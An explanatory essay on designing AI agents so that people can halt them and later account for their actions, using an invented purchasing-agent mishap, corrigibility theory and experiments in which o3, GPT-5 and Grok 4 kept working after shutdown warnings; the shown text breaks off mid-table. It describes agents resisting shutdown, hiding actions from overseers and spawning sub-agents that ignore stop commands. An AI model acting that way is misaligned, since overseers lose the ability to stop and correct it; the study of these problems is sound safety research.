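# Stopping AI agents and answering for what they did: two separate design goals

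## What it means to stop an agent and what it means to answer for one

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on outside systems, with little human approval of each step. Agents write and run software, manage files, send email and spend money, often while nobody is watching. The people who build, buy and regulate them want to be sure that somebody can halt an agent when it goes wrong, and that somebody can find out afterwards what it did and who must account for it. Researchers study how to halt agents under the names corrigibility, shutdown and interruptibility, and how to account for their actions under logging, provenance, responsibility and liability.

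In an invented case, a company that makes garden furniture uses an agent to restock parts. On Monday evening a buyer tells the agent to replenish the month's screws and fittings, then goes home. The agent misreads a catalogue that sells by the box of 100, and orders as many boxes as the buyer wanted single screws. From 11 p.m. it places ten orders an hour, averaging $3,000 each. By 2 a.m., when a night supervisor in the warehouse notices the confirmation emails piling up, the agent has committed the company to 30 orders worth $90,000. If it runs until the buyer comes in at 7 a.m., it will have placed 80 orders worth $240,000, and the suppliers, who accept free cancellations only until 6 a.m., will have begun to ship.

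The case is plausible. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts and handle purchases. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026) advises household shoppers on the same sort of accident.

At 2 a.m. the company needs a person with the authority to halt the agent, a control that works, and enough time for the halt to make a difference. The halt has to reach every process that is placing orders. It should also not make matters worse, as it would if it stopped the agent between cancelling a standing delivery and arranging the replacement. Nobody needs to know why the agent is buying so many screws, or who is at fault, in order to stop it.

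The following week, the finance director has to settle who pays. The agent may have been off for days by then, but even an excellent off switch wouldn't provide the records she needs. These are the buyer's instruction, the catalogue page as it stood that night, the orders themselves and the settings that let purchases of that size through without approval. She also needs the contracts between the company, its suppliers and the firm that sold it the purchasing software.

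### The parts of an agent and the people around it

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script. It plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes the task or needs a human's input. To do this, the model needs a harness, an environment to run in, and tools such as an email account or an ordering system.

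The harness is the software around a model that feeds it context, runs its tool calls and can record or block them. Anthropic uses the term mainly for the instructions and guardrails the model operates under, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves it for the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) defines it most fully, as infrastructure that mediates between the model's output and outside action, maintains state between model calls, constrains the choice of actions, and keeps memory, observation and recovery outside the model.

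When the furniture company's model proposes an order, it only produces text. The harness turns that text into a request to the supplier, using the company's credentials, so it is a natural place to both block and record orders. Blocking and recording are still separate engineering tasks. Liu divides the harness into eight layers, as an analytical scheme rather than a standard. Stop conditions sit in the layer that sequences the loop, operator overrides in the layer that faces people, and records of past actions in a third layer that preserves state. A builder can do one layer well and another badly. Liu's own example is a harness that caps the number of steps but stores no trajectory (the ordered sequence of model responses, tool calls and results), so auditors can check what the system cost but not how it behaved.

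An agent may also hand parts of its task to sub-agents that work in parallel, and Anthropic acknowledges that users then no longer see the work as a single thread of actions. Suppose the purchasing agent started three sub-agents, one for each supplier. Ending the main agent's process at 2 a.m. might leave all three still ordering. A week later, someone tracing an order might find that it came from a sub-agent that no longer exists and that received only the main agent's paraphrase of the buyer's words.

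The usual terms for the parties involved come from *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023. The model developer builds the model, which broadly determines what it can do. The system deployer builds and operates the larger system on top of the model, including its tools and interface. The user starts a particular agent and gives it its goals. Several parties can share a role, and one party can hold more than one. In the furniture case, an AI laboratory is the developer and the buyer is the user. The software vendor and the company share the deployer's role, since the vendor runs the harness and the company connected it to the company's accounts and set the spending limits.

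### Two definitions

An agent is stoppable if an authorised person who tried to halt it would succeed, in time and without the halt itself doing serious harm. This can be true even if nobody has ever tried to halt the agent. An agent that has behaved perfectly for a year may still not be stoppable, so an uneventful history is weak evidence of stoppability. Drills or a detailed understanding of the halting mechanism provide better evidence.

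There are two ways to stop an agent. A stop request is any instruction to halt, whether by button, message or signal, and it works only if the agent complies. An external stop ends the agent's process, access or credentials and does not need its cooperation. Corrigibility theory concerns stop requests, and whether an agent with goals would have reason to resist being stopped. Speed matters in both cases. An immediate halt at 2 a.m. spares the company 50 further orders, or $150,000. If the vendor's support desk takes an hour to find the right engineer, the agent places ten more orders, worth $30,000.

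Answerability means that people can reconstruct an agent's past actions and trace them to a person or body that must account for them. It requires both evidence and an obligation, and either can exist without the other. A company might keep a complete, time-ordered log of an agent's actions but have contracts in which every party disclaims responsibility. Another might accept responsibility for whatever its agent does but have no way to find out what it did.

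The evidence has to cover what happened in the world as well as what the agent reported. Anthropic's engineering guidance on testing agents distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The finance director should likewise compare the agent's summary with the suppliers' order books.

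The white paper's example shows why it is hard to settle who should answer for an agent. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept purchasing authority to himself, and the airline could have required a human's consent, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues conclude that at least one human entity, meaning a person, a corporation or another legal body, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. Answerability is broader, because giving an account need not involve money. A buyer may owe her manager an explanation even if she owes nobody compensation.

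An agent can be stoppable by, or answerable to, one person and not another. In the furniture case, both properties vary a good deal from person to person.

| Person | Means of halting the agent at 2 a.m. | What the person can learn a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer (user) | A stop button in the purchasing software, but she is asleep | Her own instruction and the agent's list of orders |
| Night supervisor | None, for lack of an account in the software | The confirmation emails |
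| Vendor's engineer (deployer) | Can end the main agent and its sub-agents | The log of tool calls, for as long as the vendor keeps it |
| AI laboratory (developer) | Can cut off the vendor's access to the model, which halts every other customer's agent too | The text that went into and came out of the model, if the laboratory keeps it |
| Screw supplier (third party) | None over the agent, though it can suspend the company's account | The orders, with no sign that software placed them |

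A company policy that allows "the organisation" to stop the agent would hide all of this. According to the law firm Jones Walker, writing that the organisation will review something assigns the job to nobody, and a usable AI control names the function, role or person responsible.

Both properties also come in degrees. Shavit and colleagues distinguish halting one category of action, for example by revoking an agent's financial credentials, from terminating the agent altogether. Revoking the credentials would end the screw orders but let the agent keep reading catalogues. Stops also differ in how fast they take effect, how often they work, and what state they leave unfinished tasks in. Records differ in how far back they trace an action. One set might show only that an order came from the company's account, another that a particular sub-agent placed it, and a third which instruction and catalogue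 entry led to it. Measures of auditability try to quantify these differences.

### Four properties that people confuse with them

Monitoring means watching an agent while it runs. The night supervisor was monitoring haphazardly and could not stop anything. Monitoring also doesn't guarantee a record. A dashboard that shows every order live but erases the data after a day would be useless to the finance director. According to a reading course outlined on the trade site ComplexDiscovery, retention is the difference between observing a system and having evidence about it. In the *Notre Dame Law Review*, Kolt (2026) argues that monitoring, a conventional remedy when one party acts for another, might not be effective for agents that operate at unprecedented speed and scale. If so, an agent is harder to stop when a human has to notice the trouble first. A second AI system can monitor the agent,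 but Shavit and colleagues point out that a malicious input that hijacks the agent may also hijack its monitor.

Explainability concerns why an agent acted as it did. In November 2026 an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs that he had not asked for. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent's messages clearly showed that it had put four cartons of 18 in the cart and that Smith had checked the cart out. When he demanded a reason, the agent replied that it had no good answer, then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs on his shopping list, which had no such line. Smith could therefore establish who did what, including his own part, but nobody learned why. Asking the agent was not a reliable way to find out, because, as Shavit and colleagues warned, a justification that an agent produces afterwards is likely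 to be a confabulation.

Reversibility is the ability to undo what an agent has done. Halting the agent at 2 a.m. leaves the first 30 orders in place until somebody cancels them. A company that could not halt the agent at all might still avoid most of the damage by cancelling every order at 5.55 a.m. If the agent had spent the night emailing confidential price lists to competitors, a prompt halt would have limited the harm, but nothing would have reversed it.

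Alignment here means an agent's tendency to pursue the goals its user intends. The purchasing agent may have been perfectly aligned, since it was trying to restock the company's screws and was only wrong about a unit. An agent with good aims and a false belief still needs to be stopped. Alignment with the user also does not ensure that anyone can be made to answer for what the agent does. A criminal's agent that defrauds strangers exactly as instructed is following its user's goals, and its victims still need a way to trace it to him.

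### How the two came to be separate items

The white paper treats attribution separately because of cases like the fraudster's. Shavit and colleagues list seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable, with attributability sixth and interruptibility seventh. They propose attributability for cases in which nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. They reason that a user may be deterred if he expects others to trace the harm to him. They suggest giving each running agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, that records the person it acts for. A supplier or bank could demand the identifier before a high-stakes transaction. They concede that bad actors would try to forge it, and that it would not help people who never had a chance to identify the agent that harmed them.

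The paper justifies interruptibility differently, as a crude but critical backstop against accidents and abuse. The user should always be able to trigger a graceful shutdown, the agent should not be able to tamper with the attempt, and the shutdown should extend to any sub-agents. A graceful shutdown requires preparation. For example, if an agent halts after sending two of the five invitations to a meeting, a script it launched beforehand could tell the two invitees that the meeting may not happen. The authors allow for exceptions, such as when a malfunctioning agent is assisting in a life-threatening emergency. They tested none of these practices and offered them as a starting point, with open questions listed after each.

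By 2026 the separation had become common. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on agents that sets out ten principles. The third is auditability, which the report places in the design and development stage. It requires that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. The eighth is interruptibility, in the operation stage. It requires that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with these controls.

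That second definition is broader than stoppability because it includes reversal. The Singapore principle of auditability is narrower than answerability because it covers only the records. A separate principle of traceable identity covers which agent acted and on whose behalf, but none of the ten principles determines who pays. The contributors describe methods for attributing responsibility and pricing agents' failures as still at an early stage, and leave liability and insurance among the gaps for future work.

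Mechanisms listed separately may still depend on each other. The Singapore contributors expect traceable identity to support intervention as well as attribution. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* (2026) maps common controls for agents onto a framework of 37 principles and calls such principles "analytically distinct but operationally entangled". Its table places both logging and kill switches under safety. Logging also falls under accountability and security, while kill switches also fall under human-centredness but not accountability.

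## Why a goal-directed agent might resist shutdown, and designs meant to prevent it

The vendor's engineer could halt the purchasing agent at 2 a.m. by ending its process, whether or not it cooperated. Corrigibility theory deals with agents capable enough to interfere, for instance by copying themselves to another server or persuading her that nothing is wrong. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, contrasts such agents with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. MuZero cannot interfere with its own shutdown, so whether it stops depends only on what people want, while a more powerful agent's shutdown may also depend on what the agent wants. "Wants" here describes how an agent acts and implies nothing about feelings.

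Most goals give an agent some reason to keep running. A purchasing agent that scores well for full shelves can fill more of them by working until 7 a.m. than by stopping at 2. Turner and colleagues formalized this argument in 2021. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) retells their example, in which an agent's first move takes it into a room on the left, a room on the right, or permanent shutdown. Only the rooms lead to further moves, so an agent that cares about the long run will tend to enter one to keep its later options open.

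### What corrigibility originally required

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues set four conditions for a corrigible agent. It tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent tends to repair it or at least report the problem. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct and stop it, even when it modifies itself or builds new agents.

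Accepting shutdown and not deceiving overseers are separate conditions, and an agent could meet either one alone. The purchasing agent might stop when asked but report three orders when it had placed 30, or it might refuse to stop but report every order accurately. The original notion of corrigibility therefore already included part of answerability, but only part, because its four conditions protect only the programmers. An agent could satisfy all four and still leave the screw supplier with no idea who had ordered what.

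Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to lie or to block the shutdown button. They thought that penalising these actions was an unsatisfactory solution. An agent that expects its programmers to change its goals still gains by misleading them, and the penalty gives it a reason to look for methods that fall outside the programmers' definition of deception.

To make progress, they narrowed the problem to a single shutdown button and listed five requirements for the agent's utility function, the formula that scores outcomes for it. The function should make the agent shut down when somebody presses the button and give it no reason to prevent or cause the press. It should lead the agent to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its task. Honesty is no longer a separate requirement on this shorter list and matters only where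 a lie would affect the button. Much of the later theory uses this list.

### Thornley's conditions and his first theorem

Thornley reduces the problem to three conditions. The agent must shut down when somebody presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. He includes competence because developers might pass over an agent that was easy to stop but useless, and instead build a useful one that was harder to stop.

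Thornley's first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose the agent puts the chance of a press at 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. These percentages are made up, and the theorem requires only that the chances differ in this order. The agent stops at once if the button is pressed and otherwise carries on. Its choice affects only the chance of a press. Thornley then makes six assumptions about the agent and considers whether a designer could avoid the theorem's conclusion by dropping one of them.

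| Assumption | What it requires of the agent | Prospects for giving it up |
|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | Its preference between two prospects does not change when other options appear or disappear | Utility indifference takes this route, with the failures described below |
| Backward induction | It predicts what it would do or get at the next step, and uses the prediction to choose now | The agent could not think even one step ahead |
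| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows | The natural candidate, but trainers could not be sure of success |
| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | If it is indifferent between two prospects, moving probability from one to the other leaves it indifferent | Hard to see how this would help |
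| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C | Hard to see how this would help |
| Better chances | If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of A rather than B | The agent would lack a minimum of good sense about risk |

Given all six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers carrying on, or to cause it if it prefers stopping. In outline, backward induction lets the agent treat each option as a gamble between stopping and carrying on. The two indifference assumptions and transitivity ensure that carrying on is worth the same to the agent however it got there. The options then differ only in their odds, and the better chances assumption implies that the agent picks the one most likely to lead to the outcome it prefers. In the invented example, an agent that prefers to carry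 on chooses a 90% chance of doing so over a 50% chance.

An agent with no preference between stopping and carrying on would have no reason to resist shutdown. Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely be in that position if its preferences are complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of prospects as better, worse or exactly equal. He imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and that prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, the agent can lack a preference in at most six. His third theorem shows that patience makes the problem worse. If an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, it will in some cases also give up today's 50 facts to avoid a shutdown tomorrow, and more patient agents will give up more.

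Trainers could try to instil an aversion to touching the shutdown button, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident this had worked. The agent might learn only not to block the button physically, and might still try to prevent a shutdown with misleading arguments, a decoy button or another agent. It might also hide any behaviour that it expects its overseers to dislike. For example, the purchasing agent might delete confirmation emails so that the night supervisor never grew suspicious. This would make it harder both to stop the agent and to find out what it had done.

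### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

Soares and colleagues examined a design called utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong had proposed. It starts from two utility functions, one for the task and one for shutting down properly. Simply switching from the first to the second when somebody presses a shutdown button does not work. The agent will use resources to prevent the press if it values a proper shutdown too little, or to cause the press if it values one too much. In the second case, it might deliberately do harm to alarm its programmers into pressing the button.

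The design therefore adds a correction to the shutdown score. The correction equals the task utility the agent expects if nobody presses the button, minus the shutdown utility it expects if somebody does. Suppose the purchasing agent expects 100 units from running normally and 20 from a proper shutdown. The correction is 80, which makes both cases worth 100, so the agent gains nothing by changing the odds of a press. Once somebody has pressed the button, the correction is fixed, so the agent still does best by shutting down properly.

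The same arithmetic gives the agent no incentive to avoid creating sub-agents that ignore shutdown commands. Suppose writing such sub-agents would gain it one unit of task utility, but their disobedience would lower the shutdown score from 20 to -1,000. The correction rises to 1,101, so the agent expects 101 units whether or not anyone presses the button, and it writes the sub-agents. Soares and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the gain and however large the loss after a press.

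The agent also has a reason to "manage the news" by arranging its own shutdown in case of bad luck. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 units to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It can instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the task is worth 10 in those cases, and the correction raises the value of the shutdown cases to match. The agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 instead of 5. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing damage after any disappointment so that people would press the button.

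*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines another version of the design, in which the reward for shutting down equals whatever the agent would expect once it had reached the button. That version does not necessarily remove the incentive to avoid the button altogether, and an agent might even take the button apart to put its parts to better use. Another version, which keeps the agent exactly indifferent at every moment, often leaves its choice undefined.

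### Learning from interruptions

Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from being stopped, whereas utility indifference concerns what it plans. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of interruptibility, traces the problem to Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which warned that a learning agent might respond to interruptions by disabling the red button used to stop it. They call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if it were never interrupted.

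Two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ on this. Both estimate how valuable each action is in each situation. After every step, they adjust the estimate towards the reward just received plus the value of the next situation. Q-learning bases that value on the best action available there, while Sarsa bases it on the action that actually comes next.

In a simple example, a warehouse robot at a doorway can go through and earn 10 points or turn back and earn nothing, but half the time an operator makes it turn back. The learning algorithm Sarsa includes the forced turns in its average and values the doorway at about 5. Another algorithm, Q-learning, values it at 10 because going through is still the best action there. If a job elsewhere earns 7 points, a Sarsa robot learns to avoid the doorway and the operator, while a Q-learning robot keeps coming back. Orseau and Armstrong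 showed that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a modified Sarsa can be.

Q-learning loses this advantage if its data describe the interruption incorrectly. For example, if the software records each forced turn as a failed attempt to go through the doorway, Q-learning will also value the doorway at about 5 and avoid it. The result also doesn't cover an agent that works out in advance that people might stop it. Nayebi (2025) adds in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that neither interruptibility nor utility indifference ensures that an agent is honest or that the agents it creates inherit its willingness to stop.

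### Deferring to a person who may know better

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes an agent that wants what its overseer wants but is unsure what that is. A stop request is then evidence of what the overseer wants, so the agent may do better by letting the overseer decide whether to stop it.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent acts without deferring, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it defers to a perfect overseer, she allows the action if it is worth +10 and switches the agent off if it is worth -10, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

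Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, so she allows a good action with probability 1 - *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth 6(1 - *e*) - 4*e*, or 6 - 10*e*. This exceeds 2 only when *e* is below 0.4, so the agent defers to an overseer who errs 30% of the time and overrides one who errs half the time.

With these stakes, the threshold always equals the agent's own estimate of the chance that its action is bad, which here is 0.4. An agent that is 99% sure its action is good will therefore defer only to an overseer who errs less than 1% of the time. The purchasing agent was wrong about the unit on a catalogue page, but it might have been very confident. If it was, a night supervisor who had seen only a pile of emails could hardly have been accurate enough for the agent to defer.

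Garber and colleagues, as Nayebi reports, showed that giving the human overseer more information can sometimes make the agent less willing to wait, because waiting itself conveys information. A more basic worry is that uncertainty makes an agent defer only about the things it is uncertain of. Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction but which is uncertain what produces it. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

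*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this approach with the shutdown button. It treats the shutdown problem as a special case in which the agent may block a shutdown, cause one or defer. The "incomplete preferences" in its title are a way to avoid the second theorem's conclusion, and Thornley has pursued this option furthest.

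### Removing the preference for a longer run

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents whose preferences are deliberately incomplete. They have "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens in a run and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST purchasing agent would prefer a run with correct orders to one with wrong orders if both end at 7 a.m., but it would have no preference between a run that ends at 2 and one that ends at 7, however many screws it bought in either.

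Thornley argues that an agent with no preference about how long it runs before shutdown won't pick at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it. Whatever a competent agent does, it leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, so it can only shift the odds. An agent with no preference between the two won't give anything up to shift them, a property Thornley calls neutrality. He compares it with a customer who is about to win a free ice cream, with a wheel to decide the flavour. If she has no preference between the flavours, she won't bribe the server to bias the wheel.

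His worked example is an agent that cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip, then has a 90% chance of stopping and a 10% chance of continuing to make two more. If it resists, it loses the first paperclip but has a 90% chance of continuing to make the other two. On average it makes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips by allowing shutdown and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 by resisting, so an ordinary maximiser resists. A neutral agent compares the options separately for short and long runs. It allows shutdown because that gives it one paperclip rather than none in a short run, and three rather than two in a long run.

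The proof requires that resisting shutdown leave the agent worse off for at least one length of run and better off for none. Thornley thinks this almost always holds, because resisting takes time and computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goal. One exception is when the agent happens to build a factory on top of the only shutdown button. He recommends having several ways to shut an agent down, so that it is unlikely to block all of them by chance.

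Neutral agents are also reckless. In another of his cases, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. Working honestly gives it a 99% chance of running long enough to earn another $100, while stealing gives it a 1% chance. Working therefore brings in $100 on average, and stealing brings in $3. The neutral agent still steals, because stealing brings in a dollar more than working whether the run is short or long. Thornley answers that people can still shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid theft, as often as they need to.

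That answer depends on someone discovering the theft. A neutral agent would not give up anything to hide it merely to avoid shutdown, but it could still hide the theft to stop the victim from reclaiming the money, since a refund would lower the user's balance however long the agent ran.

The problem of managing the news also arises here. Thornley describes an agent that will earn $3 late in its run if a coin lands the right way, but in that case its operators will probably shut it down first. If it builds a robot beforehand to resist that shutdown, its average earnings in the longer run rise from $2.50 to $3.33, so a neutral agent builds the robot. Thornley expects such cases to be rare, because the agent would not resist after the news arrives. It has to bind itself or another agent beforehand, which takes resources. Agents that routinely launch sub-agents may find this easier than he supposes.

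POST comes with a training method. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) use a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. This pushes the agent to vary the length while pursuing its goal well within each run. The method works in the simple grid worlds where researchers have tried it. Armstrong's utility indifference specifies a function but, as Thornley points out, no way to instil it in an agent.

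### Obedience, vigilance and ranked rewards

*Human Control* (2023), by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, models the overseer's part in shutdown as well as the agent's. In the model, the agent acts, a human responds, the agent decides whether to obey, and the system either shuts down or does not. The decision to obey is separate from the shutdown, which must include any sub-agents.

Nayebi summarises Carey and Everitt's condition, shutdown instructability, in three parts. The system shuts down with certainty if the human asks. The human asks whenever she expects stopping to be better than continuing, given what she can observe. An immediate shutdown does no harm on average. Carey and Everitt prove that these together guarantee that the human does not lose out on average. The guarantee depends on her vigilance, so it would not have covered the buyer in the furniture case, who was asleep. Nayebi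 objects that the approach requires an explicit baseline for human utility, which is hard to supply in practice.

Nayebi's own work begins with a proof that no single reward can satisfy the five shutdown requirements of Soares and colleagues across all settings of the following kind. The agent adds up a single numerical reward over time. Shutting down gives it zero reward forever, while tampering with the reward gives it more than twice the best ordinary reward from then on. Some outcomes that people consider catastrophic still give it a small positive reward. An agent that only adds up rewards will prefer any stream of positive rewards to the zeros it gets from shutting down.

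He therefore gives the agent five separate rewards, which he calls heads. In order of priority, they reward the agent for waiting for the human's decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Deference and truthfulness are separate, as they were in the original four conditions. Each head has a weight large enough that the agent cannot make up for disobedience by doing well on lower heads.

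Weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet Nayebi's requirements if task rewards lie between -1 and +1 and an irreversible act incurs the full penalty. An agent that acts without waiting moves from +1 to -1 on deference and loses 14 points. The most it could gain through truthfulness, caution and the task is 8 + 3 + 2 = 13. An agent that lies loses 8 points and could gain at most 5 from caution and the task. Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy is to wait, leave the switch working and say nothing false.

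Real agents would have to learn these heads from data, and would learn them imperfectly. Nayebi shows that, with the weights above, the chance of a violation in one round is at most 7/3 times a combined measure of learning and planning error, so an error of 0.01 allows violations in up to about 2.3% of rounds. He extends the approach to longer tasks and to agents that create other agents, and says the remaining difficulty is getting good enough training data. He also proves that if an attacker can modify the agent, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever violate the requirements.

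### Whether the danger justifies the cost

All this work assumes that resistance to shutdown is a serious possibility. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) disputes how far the arguments establish this, at least in the case that most concerns their proponents, where an agent is about to cause an existential catastrophe and people ask it to stop.

Thorstad grants that staying switched on helps with many goals, but argues that an agent may have several at once. If it also cares about human welfare and wishes, self-preservation may not serve its goals overall, especially when continuing to run would be catastrophic. Another argument for expecting resistance, from Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. Thorstad finds this implausible. He suggests that a model that has learned not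 to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. He considers the experiments in which models evaded shutdown too few and too mild to make up for the weaknesses in these arguments.

Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem describes an agent nobody has yet asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request can change an agent's choice because it is evidence that carrying on may be harmful and because it makes carrying on disobedient. An agent that respects human wishes will care whether it has been asked to stop, so it violates the assumption of indifference to attempted button manipulation.

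Thornley's earlier argument about trained aversions is the best available reply. Respect for human wishes protects people only if it is general enough to cover unfamiliar forms of interference and strong enough to outweigh a large gain, and nobody can yet verify either. Thorstad anticipates this reply and answers that trainers need the special aversion only if the agent is already inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to desist. That is a much stronger claim than saying the agent will sometimes do what people don't want.

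Thorstad has the stronger argument on existential risk, since a theorem about what follows from six assumptions cannot show how likely agents are to meet them. His point is weaker for ordinary accidents. A plea to avert the end of the world is strong evidence that something is wrong, but a warehouse supervisor's message at 2 a.m. is weak evidence to an agent confident that it is buying the right number of screws. The off-switch arithmetic shows how such an agent might discount the message. Soares and colleagues also anticipated agents that fully understand what their programmers want but have goals that favour something else.

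Thorstad also argues that the remedies reduce performance too much. In one grid world, an agent can press a button to lengthen its run and collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press it, but a POST agent does so only sometimes, even if the extra time would be worth a fortune. Thornley's partial answer is that an agent that can only shift the odds of each run length need not choose at random. It can also invest for the long term, for instance by giving up $1 now to earn $3 later. But the thieving agent passes up an average of $97 for its user, which Thornley accepts is a drawback. Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown, which his theorems were not designed to measure.

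### What is left after a successful shutdown

Even if one of these designs works and the purchasing agent stops at 2 a.m. without resisting, the finance director still has to settle who pays. None of the designs provides a record of what the agent did before it stopped.

The honesty requirements come closest. The original conditions forbid an agent to deceive its programmers, but an agent can be sincere and mistaken, as this one was about the screws. Nayebi's truthfulness head gives an agent the maximum score if every sentence it says is true, so an agent that says nothing also gets the maximum score.

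Soares and colleagues recognised that "shut down" is hard to define. They asked whether an agent halfway through constructing a building should drop its controls at once, which might endanger people nearby, or spend days taking the structure apart. They did not ask what the agent should do with its memory. An agent that erased all records of its work while shutting down could still meet all three of Thornley's conditions.

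## Whether today's agents stop, and what an external stop has to reach

We cannot tell from the theory of shutdown resistance how often today's agents carry on after someone tells them to stop. Researchers have begun to measure this by giving models tasks and interrupting them. Their experiments cover stop requests, which rely on the agent's cooperation. An external stop works without that cooperation but can fail for other reasons, as one did at OpenAI in September 2026.

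### Interrupted maths problems

Thorstad considered a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive on shutdown resistance as of mid-2026. The researchers gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and had them run a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the model received a warning that the next use of the command would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

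The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if this interrupted its task lowered its rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the instruction put allowing shutdown above any other instruction.

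Thorstad reports that in 2025 Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, eliminated resistance to shutdown in three leading models. They told the models that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem. Resistance also stayed at zero when they explained that the shutdown would wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. A model with a drive to survive should have resisted most in that case. A simpler explanation for the original resistance is that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow shutdown, and gave too much weight to finishing.

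That explanation is more reassuring about the models' goals than about accidents. The buyer in the furniture case gave her agent a task but no rule about interruptions, and o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted most under that condition. Somebody has to think to give a clear instruction beforehand, and a fairly clear one was not enough for Grok 4. Thorstad objects that the study used a single task, in which carrying on harmed nobody, and that the cases of persistent resistance came largely from one model.

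### Sixty-three thousand interruptions

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) extends the testing to many tasks. Thornley, whose theorems concern idealised agents, is a co-author. Each test starts from a recording of an agent at work. The researchers cut the recording off partway, add a stop request, and present the result to the model under test as its own work so far. The model can stop, defer the shutdown, reject it, or check the request's signature. If it checks, it gets one more turn.

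A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that software can check against the matching public key. The instructions for each task identify the trusted operator by a short form of the public key, so a model can check the signature to determine whether the operator sent the request.

The researchers wrote six requests. One is a plain request to stop. The other five give the model a reason to stop: a human overseer wants an emergency halt, a production system is down and needs the resources, a scheduler has issued a shutdown signal, the team has cancelled the task, or the model has used 95% of its token budget (its allowance of text). The researchers tested seven models with each request at ten points in each of 150 tasks, 50 from each of three sets, for a total of 63,000 tests.

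| Task set | Stopped | Carried on, deferred or refused | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported software faults) | 96.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (hard command-line tasks) | 90.3% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
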